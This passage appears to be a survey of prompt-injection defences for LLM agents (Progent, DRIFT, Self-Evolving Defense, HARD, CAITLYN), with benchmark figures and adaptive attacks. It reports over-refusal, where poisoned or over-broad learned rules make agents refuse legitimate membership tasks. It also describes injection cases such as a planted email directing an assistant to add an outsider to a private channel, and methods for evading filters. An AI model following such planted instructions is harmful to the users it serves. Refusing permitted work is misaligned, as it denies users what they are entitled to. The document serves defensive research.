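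The hardest cases for an honest user come when the agent has to learn the right action from untrusted content. In one of Ma and colleagues' tests, a user asked the agent to fetch an electricity bill from a website and pay it, following the instructions in the bill. The payee's account number appeared only in the bill, and ROPE couldn't tell it from one an attacker had put there, so it refused the payment although there was no attack. Conseca's generator would have had to allow payments to any account or to none. Progent and DRIFT instead let the policy change after the agent has started reading.

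## Access rules that change as the agent reads: Progent and DRIFT

Progent and DRIFT begin much as Conseca does, with a model that writes a policy from the user's request before the agent reads anything. But a model can then revise the policy as the agent works. This could let an agent pay a bill like the one ROPE blocked. It also means the text of a bill or an email can influence what the agent is allowed to do.

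### Progent's rules

Shi and colleagues write a Progent policy as a list of rules, each covering one tool:

allow or forbid *tool* when {*conditions*}, fallback *response*

The conditions test the call's arguments by comparing numbers, looking for a value in a list or matching a pattern. When the rule blocks a call, the fallback determines whether the software stops the agent, asks the user, or returns a message that explains the refusal so the agent can try something else. Program code checks the forbid rules first, then the allow rules, and blocks any call that no rule covers.

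People write general rules that apply to every task, and a model writes the rest for each task. The general rules take priority, so the model can't permit anything they forbid. Alice's company could forbid outside addresses in private channels, and Alice couldn't override this rule by asking. Several parties can add general rules, which are ranked by each party's authority.

In the AgentDojo tests, the general rules allowed harmless tools that read information and forbade nothing, so the model decided which payments, messages and invitations to permit.

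After each tool call, Progent can update the policy in two stages. In the first, a model sees the user's request, the available tools and the call the agent has just made, and decides whether the result could affect the policy. It doesn't see the result, so an injection there can't influence this decision. Sending an email, for example, usually reveals nothing relevant, and the update stops there. If the result could matter, a second model call reads it and writes a new policy:

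P′ = U(u, c, r, P)

Here u is the user's request, c is the tool call, r is its result, and P is the current policy. Conseca's generator never receives r, which may contain text from an attacker.

### Updating the policy for Alice's task

Suppose Alice asks her assistant to add the new colleague, and a general rule lets it search her inbox. The search returns Bob's email and also the outsider's. If the outsider's instruction misleads the updater, the policy might grow like this:

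| Text the model has read | Permission it adds |
|---|---|
| Alice's request | None beyond reading, because the request doesn't name the colleague |
| Bob's email | Invite Dora's address and add her to the channels Bob lists |
| The outsider's email | Add an outside address to a private channel |

The assistant can't finish the task without the permission that comes from Bob's email. But the permission the outsider wants also arrives as text in a search result. The first stage of the update doesn't help, because searching an inbox for a colleague's details could affect the policy. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* also warns that Progent's updates may relax its constraints when tool results contain adversarial prompts.

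### Results with GPT-4o and with weaker models

In their 2025 tests, Shi and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o both to run the agent and to write its policies. Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 41.2% to 2.2%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 76% of its tasks with Progent and 79% without it.

The researchers also tested a version that kept the first policy throughout each task. The agent completed 70% of its tasks and 3.8% of attacks succeeded, so a policy written from the request alone provided most of the security.

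Updates helped most in the Slack environment, where they raised the number of completed tasks from 13 to 19 out of 21 (61.9% to 90.5%). Attack success there rose only from zero to about 1%. In Banking, updates cut attack success from 9.7% to 2.8%, probably because the updater can also tighten a policy, for instance by limiting payments to one account once the agent has found the right one. In each of the other two environments, the agent completed one fewer task with updates.

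These benefits depended on which model wrote the policies. The table shows attack success across AgentDojo when GPT-4o ran the agent and different models wrote the policies.

| Policy model | First policy kept | Policy updated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| o3-mini | 3.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.2% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2.5% | 13.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.1% | 19.4% |

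Llama wrote the safest first policies but the most dangerous updates. In the Slack environment, attack success under its policies rose from zero to 35% once it could update them. Updates also did little to help the four weaker models complete tasks, raising their completion rates by at most about four percentage points. A model may therefore be able to write a good policy from an honest request but unable to revise it safely after reading an attacker's text.

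### Attacks on the updater

The attacks behind these figures targeted the agent, not the updater. Shi and colleagues also tested three texts aimed at the updater, again with GPT-4o. One was meant to prevent an update. The other two were meant to get the updater to permit whatever the injected instruction needed, one in general terms and the other more specifically.

In the worst case, the overall attack success rate rose from 2.2% to 4.0%. Shi and colleagues call the updater robust on this evidence, which is fair for the average but too generous for Banking, where the general text raised the rate from 2.8% to 12.5% (from 4 to 18 of 144 cases). In Travel, the specific text raised it from 5.7% to 10.0%.

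All three were fixed texts, but a real attacker could keep rewriting them until one worked. In a revised version of the paper, Shi and colleagues added a test with AgentVigil, an automated attacker that several of them had helped build. They report that it raised attack success only slightly.

Independent evidence also favours Progent. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with the automated attacker later used against ROPE. Five of the defences had kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero on a GPT-4o-mini agent. The automated attacker found injections that worked against all five except Progent. For example, it raised the attack success rate against PIGuard, a classifier, from zero to 28%.

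However, this attacker had to guess the kind of defence it faced, knowing only whether its injections worked, so it may never have tried to influence the updater. It is also unclear how much updating the test involved. Another group used GPT-4o-mini for every role in Progent and measured 9.4% attack success under fixed attacks, so AutoDojo's near-zero starting rate suggests a different setup. If that setup used a stronger policy model or no updates, we can learn little from the result about a weak updater.

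### Checking whether an update loosens the policy

The revised version of Progent no longer lets the updater loosen the policy by itself. It compares the old and new policies with an SMT solver, a program that can determine by logic whether any values satisfy a set of conditions. The solver looks for a tool call that the new policy would allow and the old one would block. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, an update takes effect automatically only when

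A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any other update is an expansion and needs approval. Shi and colleagues call this guarantee monotonic confinement, meaning that the agent's permissions can only shrink unless someone or something approves an expansion. An attacker's wording can still mislead the updater but can't change the solver's answer.

Progent claims that neither Conseca nor DRIFT can provide this guarantee. This is unfair to Conseca, which never changes its policy during a task and so never expands the agent's permissions.

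In Alice's case, the solver would flag both Dora's invitation and the outsider's, because the first policy allowed neither. The solver can't distinguish the invitation Alice wants from the other, so an approver decides whether to allow each one. A developer can set the approver to accept or reject every expansion, follow fixed rules for particular tools, or ask a person.

Shi and colleagues report that attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0% with automatic acceptance. Accepting every expansion makes the solver's check irrelevant, so this drop isn't evidence for the solver. The 1.0% also isn't directly comparable with the earlier 2.2%, because the revised test left out two attacks that steer the agent towards a different hotel. Automatic rejection gave the best security of the fully automatic settings, but the agent completed fewer tasks.

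When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. But the researchers assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who would reject any expansion that added a malicious address, and that assumption almost guarantees the result. Alice might not know whether an unfamiliar address in an expansion belonged to her new colleague.

Shi and colleagues also found that only 6% of updates needed approval, and concluded that the burden on users is low. But the burden depends on how often something unexpected comes up during a task, which is rare in AgentDojo.

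A narrower policy can also be harmful, even though the solver accepts it. Suppose the first policy allows the assistant to invite anyone, because Alice didn't name the colleague. If the outsider's email misleads the updater about who the colleague is, the new policy might allow only the outsider's address. This policy is stricter than the old one, so it takes effect automatically, and the assistant can then invite the outsider but not Dora. The solver's guarantee would keep the outsider from being invited only if the first policy already did.

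### Whether policies have to change

Xiang and colleagues argued in March 2026 that Progent's update mechanism is not "security-aware" because it passes unrestricted tool results to the model that revises the policy, which leaves the mechanism vulnerable to attacks designed for that model. Their position paper doesn't demonstrate such an attack. The objection applies less strongly to the revised Progent, where a misled updater can propose an expansion but not approve it. It still applies in full if the approver accepts everything.

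Xiang and colleagues still see a need to update policies. In one of their examples, a user wants a chart of last week's sales, and the agent finds that the billing service has moved its data to a new address. An agent with a fixed plan may keep trying the old address and never finish. In another, a developer asks an agent to find out why a service is crashing. The evidence is in a log that nobody mentioned, and the agent can learn only from that log which code files it has to read or change, so nobody could have listed them when the task began.

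A policy could include branches for such surprises, such as permission to look up a new address if the old one fails. Xiang and colleagues argue that there are too many possible failures to list, particularly in debugging. An attacker who can influence the results may also be able to choose which branch the agent takes, for example by faking an error.

They criticise several other designs for related reasons. CaMeL, a 2025 defence, turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads anything, so it can't adapt to what the agent finds. PFI replaces untrusted tool results with placeholders, which may hide something the agent needs. AgentArmor lets the agent change its plan freely but tracks where data came from using a model that reads the attacker's text.

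Xiang and colleagues agree with Shi and colleagues that a policy can be updated, but disagree about how to do it safely. Xiang and colleagues want any model that judges an update to see as little untrusted text as possible and to make only a narrow decision. DRIFT partly does this.

### How DRIFT decides

In DRIFT (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the model makes a series of smaller decisions instead of writing a new policy after each result. Three components handle these decisions.

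The first component, the planner, reads only the user's request. It lists the shortest sequence of tool calls that should complete the task, with a checklist of what each call's arguments should be or where they should come from. For Alice's request, the planner might list calls to search the inbox, invite a user and add that user to channels. It can't name Dora, but it can require the invitee's address to come from the inbox.

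The second, the validator, acts when the agent departs from this plan. A model classifies the unexpected call as Read, Write or Execute, where Execute covers actions that involve a third party, such as sending an email. DRIFT approves every Read call. For Write and Execute calls, a model receives the user's request, the planned sequence and the actual sequence, and outputs yes or no on whether the agent is still working on the user's task. DRIFT adds the call to the plan if the output is yes, and otherwise requests the user's approval. The researchers' tests count these approval requests as refusals.

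The third component, the isolator, is a model that reads each tool result before it enters the agent's memory. It lists any instructions that conflict with the user's request, and ordinary code then masks them. This can stop attacks that affect only the agent's reply, such as a planted hotel recommendation. Progent can't stop these attacks because it checks only tool calls.

Li and colleagues added the components one at a time to a GPT-4o-mini agent and tested each version on AgentDojo:

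| Version | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 64% | 48% | 30.7% |
| Planner | 43% | 36% | 2.1% |
| Planner and validator | 58% | 46% | 5.4% |
| All three | 57% | 51% | 1.4% |
| Isolator only | 61% | 50% | 9.0% |

Letting the validator approve departures from the plan recovered most of the lost tasks but more than doubled attack success. Adding the isolator then brought attack success below the level of the fixed plan. DRIFT's low final attack success rate therefore depends on a model that has to read the attacker's text and recognise the attack.

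Li and colleagues also found that DRIFT and Progent were about equally secure when both ran entirely on GPT-4o, with attack success rates of 1.7% and 2.2%. With GPT-4o-mini, the rates were 1.4% and 9.4%. Li and colleagues suggest that writing a new policy is too open-ended for a weak model, whereas sorting tools into three classes and answering yes or no is much easier. This explanation fits Progent's own results with weaker models. DRIFT's advantage also isn't entirely due to its isolator, since its attack success rate without one was 5.4%, still well below Progent's 9.4%.

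### Weak points in DRIFT

In Alice's case, the outsider wants the assistant to add someone to a channel. The plan already includes that action, so the validator may never check it. The outsider's address also comes from the inbox, so it may well pass the checklist. That leaves the isolator, which has to keep Bob's instructions and mask the outsider's, even if the outsider presents them as part of the same onboarding.

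Approving every Read is also risky. Fetching a web page looks like reading, but its address can carry private information to whoever runs the site. If a model classifies the fetching tool as Read, DRIFT will let the agent use the tool even when doing so has nothing to do with the plan.

Li and colleagues ran two adaptive tests, both on the isolator, which they considered the only component an attacker could target. Handwritten text telling the isolator that there was nothing to report raised attack success from 1.4% to 2.1%, and the automated attacker PAIR raised it to 2.0%. Both increases are small, but Li and colleagues developed the PAIR attacks on only a few sampled cases.

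Xiang and colleagues doubt that the isolator is the only target. They accept that removing untrusted text makes the validator harder to attack, but think an attacker could still mislead it by steering the agent's sequence of actions. Neither of DRIFT's adaptive tests examined this kind of attack. Chaowei Xiao is an author of both papers, so the criticism comes partly from DRIFT's own team.

### What AgentDojo hides

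Xiang and colleagues say that many defences look better than they are because the usual tests are too easy. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan or policy. A defence can therefore do well by holding an agent to its first plan, even if that would make the agent useless for less predictable work.

The count of six comes from *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) and understates how useful updates are. It appears to cover only tasks where the agent can't foresee which actions it will need, such as carrying out a to-do list in someone's email. Three of the six tasks that the DRIFT paper identifies as open-ended are in Slack, but Progent completed six more Slack tasks with updates than without them. Progent's policies restrict the person as well as the action, so an agent that knows it will have to invite someone may still need an update once it learns whom.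 Some updates may just correct a first policy that was stricter than necessary.

AgentDojo is easy in other ways. Its tasks take about three and a half steps on average and usually involve one or two applications. Its emails and web pages rarely contain instructions that the agent should follow, so a defence loses little by ignoring all instructions in them. Real pages often contain such instructions, for example to log in before checking out.

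The attacks are limited too. Xiang and colleagues point out that the attacker usually wants an action quite unlike the one the user wants, which is easier to block than, say, an inflated version of a payment the user requested. The standard attack texts are also fixed.

AgentDyn was built as a harder benchmark. Each of its 60 tasks requires the agent to revise its plan and follow at least one helpful instruction it finds along the way. The tasks take about seven steps on average, and the agent has around 33 tools, compared with 20 in AgentDojo. Li and colleagues found that none of nine well-known defences performed acceptably. Progent completed far fewer tasks, which they attribute to the difficulty of writing accurate permissions for so many tools. They attribute DRIFT's losses to its dependence on the first plan.

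Le and colleagues tested DRIFT on both benchmarks in 2026, with the newer model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, as a comparison for their own defence:

| | AgentDojo: no defence | AgentDojo: DRIFT | AgentDyn: no defence | AgentDyn: DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 49.0% | 3.7% | 33.0% | 2.1% |
| Tasks completed, no attack | 89.7% | 86.6% | 73.3% | 28.3% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 44.4% | 76.1% | 49.1% | 28.2% |

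On AgentDojo, DRIFT makes the agent only slightly less useful when there is no attack and much more useful under attack. On AgentDyn, it blocks nearly all the attacks, but without an attack the agent completes only 17 of the 60 tasks, compared with 44 without DRIFT. Even under attack, the agent would complete more AgentDyn tasks with no defence, but many attacks would succeed.

DRIFT had the opposite problem on DTap, a collection of simulated workplaces that Le and colleagues also used. The DeepSeek agent completed almost as many legitimate tasks with DRIFT as without it, but many attacks got through. Planted instructions succeeded 33% of the time in customer-management tasks, down from 87%, and 58% of the time in workflow tasks, down from 79%. Each defence in this test also had an extra guard that could block unsafe tool calls, so DRIFT alone might have done worse.

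Le and colleagues' adaptive tests of DRIFT used jailbreaks, which it isn't designed to stop. The automated attacker AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 80% of the time against the DeepSeek model with DRIFT, down from 98% without it. Another automated attacker, X-Teaming, did at least as well with DRIFT as without it. These results don't show how well DRIFT would resist an adaptive prompt injection.

DRIFT may lose less utility in practice than the AgentDyn tests suggest, because a real user could approve some of the actions it is unsure about. But approval is also riskiest on open-ended tasks. Ma and colleagues sorted user requests in the AutoDojo tests by how much they left open, and found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user named no action and told the agent to do whatever an email or web page required. A user who has delegated the decision may not know which of the agent's actions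 to approve.

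## A rulebook learned from past failures: Self-Evolving Defense

Conseca, Progent and DRIFT write a policy for one task and discard it when the task ends, so they carry over nothing from an attack that gets through. Self-Evolving Defense (SED), which Le and colleagues published in September 2026, turns successful attacks into written rules that it keeps for later tasks. It doesn't retrain the model, and it uses the same method for jailbreaks, prompt injection and unsafe code.

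### From a failure to a rule

SED repeats the same steps for every request:

1. Software searches the store for relevant rules and adds them to the agent's system prompt.
2. The agent carries out the task.
3. A judge, which is a separate model call, reads the full record of what happened and decides whether it was harmful.
4. If it was, another call writes up to three rules that would have prevented the harm.
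5. SED files each rule in a tree, where later searches can find it.

If M is the store, τ the record of the episode and J the judge, then

M′ = M if J(τ) = harmless

M′ = M with new rules from τ if J(τ) = harmful

Everything SED learns therefore depends on the judge. The agent and the judge ran on the same base model in the tests, so an attack might mislead both. SED would then learn no rule from it, and the same attack could work again. Le and colleagues did not examine whether a stronger or different judge would do better.

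Each stored policy has six parts. The table summarises one that SED wrote during the HarmBench tests.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Name | Developer-mode role-play jailbreak |
| Description | Stops the assistant from complying when a user invents a mode that overrides its guidelines |
| Scope | Requests that combine such a mode with content the assistant would normally refuse |
| Detection | Signs to look for, such as a persona with no content restrictions |
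| Response | Reject the role-play, refuse the harmful content, and help with any harmless task inside it |
| Harm | The assistant had accepted such a mode and written false claims about election fraud |

To file a new rule, SED finds the five stored rules with the most similar names. If none is close, the new rule goes at the top level. Otherwise a model merges it with an existing rule, places it above one as a more general version, adds it separately, or groups it with related rules under a shared parent. In the last case the model rewrites the parent to cover the whole group. Parents are also rules, so a parent may catch a variant that none of the specific rules covers.

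The search for relevant rules uses a text encoder φ, which turns a passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. For a request x and the text of a rule p, the score is

s(x, p) = cos(φ(x), φ(p))

SED goes down the ranking and picks three rules, with at most two from the same family. It also adds the nearest general rule above each.

This works naturally for a jailbreak because the request contains the attack, but in a prompt injection the attack is in material the assistant reads while carrying out a harmless request. Alice's request to add a colleague would probably retrieve a rule about membership changes, but if the outsider's email told the assistant to forward her contracts instead, the search might find no rule about forwarding. In DTap's simulated workplaces, SED supplied rules at every turn, which may reduce this problem.

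### Results against fixed attacks

On AgentDojo, SED cut the success rate of attacks against DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 49.0% to 0.42%. With no attack present, the agent completed about 90% of its tasks, the same as without SED. Under attack, its completion rate rose from 44% to 88%. On the harder AgentDyn, SED cut the attack success rate from 33% to 0.5%, again without reducing task completion when no attack was present. The AgentDyn result is perhaps more impressive, because DRIFT achieved similar security there only by making the agent far less useful.

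The AgentDojo figure probably overstates SED's performance. Each attacker goal recurs across many user tasks, so a rule learned from one successful attack applies to many later cases. Noor and Jiang also point out that SED's released AgentDojo evaluation used the benchmark's own checker to select which episodes entered the store. The checker has access to whether an attack worked, which no deployed system would have. When they used SED's judge instead, SED still blocked all 60 injection attempts in a smaller Slack test, although some of its rules there were too broad.

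On DTap, attacks succeeded much less often but remained a serious risk. The success rate for planted instructions fell from 79–90% to 19–26%, depending on the workplace. For malicious users, it fell from 83–97% to 22–31%.

One coding result is doubtful. The share of the agent's working software fixes that could expose sensitive information fell from 19% to 3%. But in one example from Le and colleagues, the agent added similar logging lines with and without SED, and the grader called one version vulnerable and the other safe. They acknowledge that such inconsistencies were common in the test.

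Some of the remaining attacks succeeded because SED found no relevant rule, and others because the agent didn't follow the rule it had. In one case, the agent told a supposed student that it couldn't provide an attack on a database, then provided a working outline of one, presented as an explanation of the syntax.

### Results against attackers who adapt

Le and colleagues also tested SED on HarmBench against the automated attackers AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming. The table includes GuardAgent, a defence in which a model checks each proposed action.

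| Agent | AutoDAN-Turbo: no defence | GuardAgent | SED | X-Teaming: no defence | GuardAgent | SED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98.0% | 87.8% | 17.8% | 50.0% | 47.4% | 7.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 30.3% | 38.4% | 7.1% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 19.4% | 19.2% | 10.4% | 28.1% | 20.9% | 10.5% |

SED's advantage is very large on DeepSeek and smaller on the other two models, which resist more attacks unaided. On those two models, SafeHarbor, a defence that retrieves safety rules from a store prepared in advance, came within four percentage points of SED in three of the four comparisons.

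The attacks that still succeeded against SED also took more attempts. In one run of 100 harmful requests to DeepSeek, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 98 without a defence, typically at the third attempt. With SED it succeeded on 10, and half of those took more than 11 attempts. *EvoDefense* (Li, 2026), which studies defences that evolve alongside their attackers, also reports a drop in AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate, from 29.4% to 8.4% on HarmBench against Gemini 3 Flash.

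SED started each test with an empty store, and the earliest attacks in this run succeeded before it had learned anything. These early failures have little effect on an average over hundreds of requests. But if an attacker wants only one thing and gets it on the first day, what SED learns afterward comes too late. Le and colleagues suggest shipping SED with rules learned beforehand, which would help if the first real attack resembled one of the practice attacks.

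### What the written rules add

Le and colleagues added the parts of SED to the DeepSeek agent one at a time to find out which ones matter. RedCode, in the last column, tests whether an agent will run risky code.

| What the agent receives | AutoDAN-Turbo | X-Teaming | RedCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.0% | 50.0% | 95.6% |
| Records of past successful attacks | 42.3% | 19.7% | 25.6% |
| Rules written from those records | 28.1% | 14.0% | 13.7% |
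| Rules organised in a tree (full SED) | 17.8% | 7.8% | 11.3% |

Most of the improvement came from showing the agent records of earlier attacks, without any model-written rules. Turning the records into rules and organising them helped further. Against the two adaptive attackers, these two steps together more than halved the attacks that still succeeded.

Le and colleagues argue that SED doesn't work merely by making the prompt longer, because rules condense many attacks into less text. This is a good argument for the last two steps, but it doesn't cover the first. They also report no comparison with a fixed set of good human-written safety rules under the same "mandatory" heading, so it's unclear how much of the benefit requires learning from failures.

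### The same model as a guard

SED might also help just because the model takes a second look. Le and colleagues tested this with GuardAgent. They ran it on the same base model as the agent and gave it a safety specification, the user's task and one proposed action at a time. Against DeepSeek, the attack success rates were still 87.8% for AutoDAN-Turbo and 47.4% for X-Teaming, little better than with no defence.

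The SED paper concludes that SED works because its judge reads whole episodes and because its rules accumulate. Reading whole episodes plausibly helps against harmful projects made of ordinary steps. Each action serves the task the malicious user set, so a guard that sees only one action may find nothing wrong. On DTap, malicious users succeeded 65% to 93% of the time against GuardAgent.

But the two defences differ in too many ways for the comparison to settle the matter. GuardAgent decides before the agent acts, whereas SED's judge has access to the result. GuardAgent blocks actions, while SED changes the instructions that the agent reads before it starts. The version of GuardAgent in these tests also made its decision in one short model call, and most HarmBench requests ask for text, whereas GuardAgent was built to check actions.

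The evidence for accumulated rules is stronger than the evidence for reading whole episodes. In the experiment that added SED's parts one at a time, organising the same kind of experience better reduced attack success from 42% to 18%. No experiment varied how much of the episode the judge could read. A fairer test would give GuardAgent the rules that SED had learned, or show SED's judge only one action at a time.

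### Freezing the store, and the cost to ordinary work

A store that stops changing is easier to inspect, but SED loses some protection when learning stops. Le and colleagues froze the store after 100 harmful requests while X-Teaming continued to attack a GLM-5.2 agent. Over the whole run, 23.4% of the attacks succeeded without a defence, 13.4% with the frozen store and 9.4% with continued learning. The frozen store reduced successful attacks by about 70% as much as continued learning did. These totals probably understate the value of continued learning, because they include the first 100 requests, when the two versions were identical.

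Freezing the store also reduced performance on legitimate tasks less than continued learning did. On AgentHarm's harmless tasks, the DeepSeek agent scored 66.9% with no store, 64.7% with a frozen store of 14 rules learned from attacks, and 63.1% when SED kept learning during those tasks. The frozen rules still raised over-refusal from zero to 5.1%.

The extra loss came from the judge's mistakes. Some harmless tasks include a step that looks criminal in isolation, such as paying an investigator through a hidden website. The judge marked these episodes as harmful, and SED wrote rules that blocked similar legitimate tasks.

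Elsewhere the measured losses were small. With a frozen store of 40 rules, the agent answered 96.0% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, down from 97.6%. With DeepSeek, SED lowered the score on DTap's legitimate tasks by at most about one percentage point. These scores don't capture all the inconvenience. In one DTap case, a user asked the agent to deal with the requests in recent emails, and a planted email contained an instruction to delete two sales records worth $223,000. Without SED, the agent deleted them. With SED, it stopped and asked the user to confirm everything, including the legitimate updates. This was sensible, but it returned much of the work to the user.

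SED can save computation during a task because the agent refuses harmful requests early instead of taking many steps to carry them out. On DTap's coding tasks, it used fewer tokens than the undefended agent. That count excludes the tokens used by the judge, which had to read all 1,424 episodes to find the 96 it considered harmful. SED condensed those 96 episodes into 23 rules.

### General rules and literal patterns

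SED writes its rules in prose, which the agent can ignore or misread. A system could avoid that risk by turning each failure into a pattern for code to match instead. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, August 2026) compared the two approaches with a system called HARD.

In HARD, a model reads each failed episode and decides how to prevent a repeat. If the agent showed poor judgment, such as by trusting the wrong source, a second model revises a short list of general policies in the agent's system prompt. If the harm came from a recognisable command, another model writes a pattern, and ordinary code checks each tool call against it before the call runs. Unlike SED, HARD used a judge (GLM-5) from a different model family than the agent (DeepSeek-V4-Flash), which should make the two less likely to fail in the same way.

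Ruan and colleagues let HARD learn from half of the tasks in each attack category and tested it on the other half. The table shows how often attacks succeeded when the user was malicious. One adaptive attack rewrites a harmful request after feedback, and the other spreads the harmful goal over several plausible requests.

| Defence | Fixed requests | Rewritten after feedback | Spread over several requests |
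|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 36.1% | 30.9% |
| Patterns only | 53.0% | 32.5% | 26.5% |
| Written policies only | 16.9% | 27.7% | 4.8% |
| Both | 12.1% | 26.5% | 12.1% |

Against the attack spread over several requests, written policies alone did much better than patterns alone. They also did better than the two combined: the attack succeeded on 4.8% of tasks with policies alone and 12.1% with both. But that is only 4 and 10 successes in 83 tasks, so the difference could be chance. The written policies had little advantage when the attacker rewrote a single request after feedback, so they don't resist every kind of adaptation.

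The patterns failed mainly because they were too literal. The patterns-only version accumulated 97 patterns over five rounds. The spread-out attack's success rate fell from 37% to 23% on tasks the defense had learned from, but only from 29% to 27% on new ones. In one case, the attacker assembled a forbidden command from fragments over several turns. None of the combined version's 18 patterns matched the result, but the policies-only version had learned a general rule about disguised commands and refused.

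Ruan and colleagues think the combined version did worse here because the patterns handled many of the failures, so the policy writer had fewer to learn general principles from. This explanation fits the case above, though they didn't test it directly.

Patterns do have one advantage, which is that a user's stated reason for a request can't change what they block. In another case, a user asked the agent to search a computer for programs that could give an intruder greater privileges, and described this as a security audit. After one failure, HARD wrote a pattern that blocked the search command. The written policy made an exception for authorised administrators, and the agent applied it because the user claimed to be doing an audit. However, the pattern would also block a real administrator.

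The results also depend on which model writes the rules. When Ruan and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to write them in tests with poisoned agent memory, attack success fell from 64% to 20%, but the agent's score for completing users' tasks under attack fell from 58% to 7%. With GLM-5.2, attack success fell to 14% and the task score rose to 86%. Both models had learned from the same failures, so GPT-5.5's rules must have been far more restrictive than necessary.

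### When the attacker can read the rules

CAITLYN, another system from August 2026, uses its learned rules as a filter, scanning web pages, files and other untrusted text before the agent reads them. In *CAITLYN*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2026) call each rule a defence skill, which is a small folder containing a description, some settings, and either a script or a prompt for a model.

When an attack gets through, a model drafts new skills. It sees only a summary of the attack's features, such as its length and keywords, along with some similar attacks from an existing collection. Withholding the attack's raw text limits the attacker's influence on the draft. Program code then checks that each new skill detects every example of the attack and flags no more than one of five harmless samples. A separate model reviews each skill, and a final filter removes any that are too broad.

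These checks reject most of what the model writes. In the main experiment, 77 attempts produced 24 skills that passed the first checks, and only 4 of those passed the final filter. All four were scripts that looked for narrow combinations of features, including a particular range of lengths.

Liang and colleagues tested CAITLYN on 200 new attacks that plant false facts, such as altered contact details in a supplier's record, instead of obvious commands. Across three agents, 77% to 80% of the attacks succeeded when CAITLYN had only its original 24 skills. After it learned the four new ones, about 39% succeeded.

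The improvement varied widely across the nine attack families. The new skills stopped nearly every attack in three families and almost none in four others. The remaining two families had never worked against any agent. The 200 attacks also included the 100 from which CAITLYN had learned. In a separate test of detection alone, CAITLYN learned from one family at a time, and its detection rate on the other 100 attacks rose only from 16% to 30%. When it learned from all the families at once, it produced no usable skill, because no single skill could match such different attacks.

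Literal rules like these should be easy to evade once an attacker knows them. Liang and colleagues gave an attacking model the source code of the four skills and up to five attempts to rewrite each of 113 attacks that CAITLYN had blocked. After each attempt, they told the model whether CAITLYN had caught the rewritten attack.

The attacker had to keep its original target, such as a particular web address. In 50 of the cases, the target alone triggered a skill, so no rewrite could succeed. The attacker evaded detection in 38 of the other 63, or 60%. A real attacker could often register a new address, so the overall evasion rate of 34% probably underestimates what a real attacker could achieve. On the other hand, Liang and colleagues didn't check whether the rewritten attacks would still have fooled an agent.

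They then gave the 38 successful rewrites back to CAITLYN. It wrote one more skill, which caught all of them, but the share of harmless texts it wrongly flagged rose from 0.4% to 2.0%. This shows that CAITLYN can repair a gap quickly once it has examples of the attacks, but the attacker didn't get to read the new skill and try again. If every round of evasion adds a similar number of false alarms, an attacker could gradually make the filter a nuisance to legitimate users, even if each update catches the latest attacks.

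## How one attack can teach a defence the wrong rule

An attacker who makes a filter flag more and more harmless text turns it against the people it protects. This idea predates language models. In *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, Chung and Mok (2006) studied systems that detect computer worms and automatically write signatures, the patterns a network filter uses to recognise malicious traffic. They showed that an attacker could make such a system deny service to the network it was guarding, and called this an allergy attack.

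Language models have the same weakness. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, found strings of about 30 characters that made Llama Guard 3 reject over 97% of legitimate requests. The attacker needed a copy of the guard model to find the strings and a way to insert them into the user's prompts. Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Hoist with His Own Petard*, planted text on dangerous subjects in a database that a model consults before it answers. With one planted text per question, GPT-4 failed to answer 79% of the harmless questions targeted in one collection and about 25% in two others.

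These attacks work only while the attacker's text is in the prompt or the database. Noor and Jiang instead got a defence, SED, to write the obstructive text itself and keep it. SED judges each finished episode and turns the harmful ones into stored rules.

### From one email to a rule against invitations

In Alice's office, the attack would go like this:

1. The outsider's email tells the assistant to add an outside address to a private channel, and the assistant does so.
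2. SED's judge reads the record and correctly marks the episode as harmful.
3. A model writes a rule from the episode. It should write that the assistant must not follow membership changes requested in untrusted messages. Instead, it writes that adding people to channels is dangerous.
4. Alice later asks the assistant to add Dora to a channel. SED retrieves the rule, and the assistant refuses.

Only the third step goes wrong. A safeguard that accepted any rule stricter than the existing ones would let this rule through.

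The closest precedent is an attack on agents that learn to do ordinary tasks better. In *OEP*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave such agents correct solutions to unusual problems, along with warnings that any other method would lead to disaster. The agents turned these into general rules and applied them where they didn't work. A GPT-4o agent's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 91% to 40%. The attack succeeded 59% of the time with the warnings and 15% without them.

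The attack on these agents was weak when they learned mostly from ordinary cases. SED lacks this protection because it passes only harmful episodes to the model that writes its rules. That model never gets a legitimate invitation to compare with the attack, which may be why a single episode is enough to teach it the wrong rule.

### What one episode did

Noor and Jiang used AgentDojo's Slack environment. The agent ran on Nemotron, an open model with 30 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash judged the episodes and wrote the rules. In ten "clean" runs, SED had learned from one ordinary injection. In ten "poisoned" runs, it had also learned from an episode in which the agent followed a planted instruction to add an outsider to a private channel. The researchers then froze the store and gave the agent legitimate requests.

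| | Clean SED | Poisoned SED |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate membership and invitation tasks completed | 50 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| Runs with at least one refusal of these tasks | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Unrelated Slack tasks completed | 100% | 100% |

The poisoned defence also blocked all 60 attempts at prompt injection. Without any stored rules, the injection had succeeded in all six places where the researchers tried it. An operator who tracked only attacks and general performance would therefore see nothing wrong. But a rule against all membership changes stops both planted and real requests, so blocking the injections doesn't show that SED could tell them apart.

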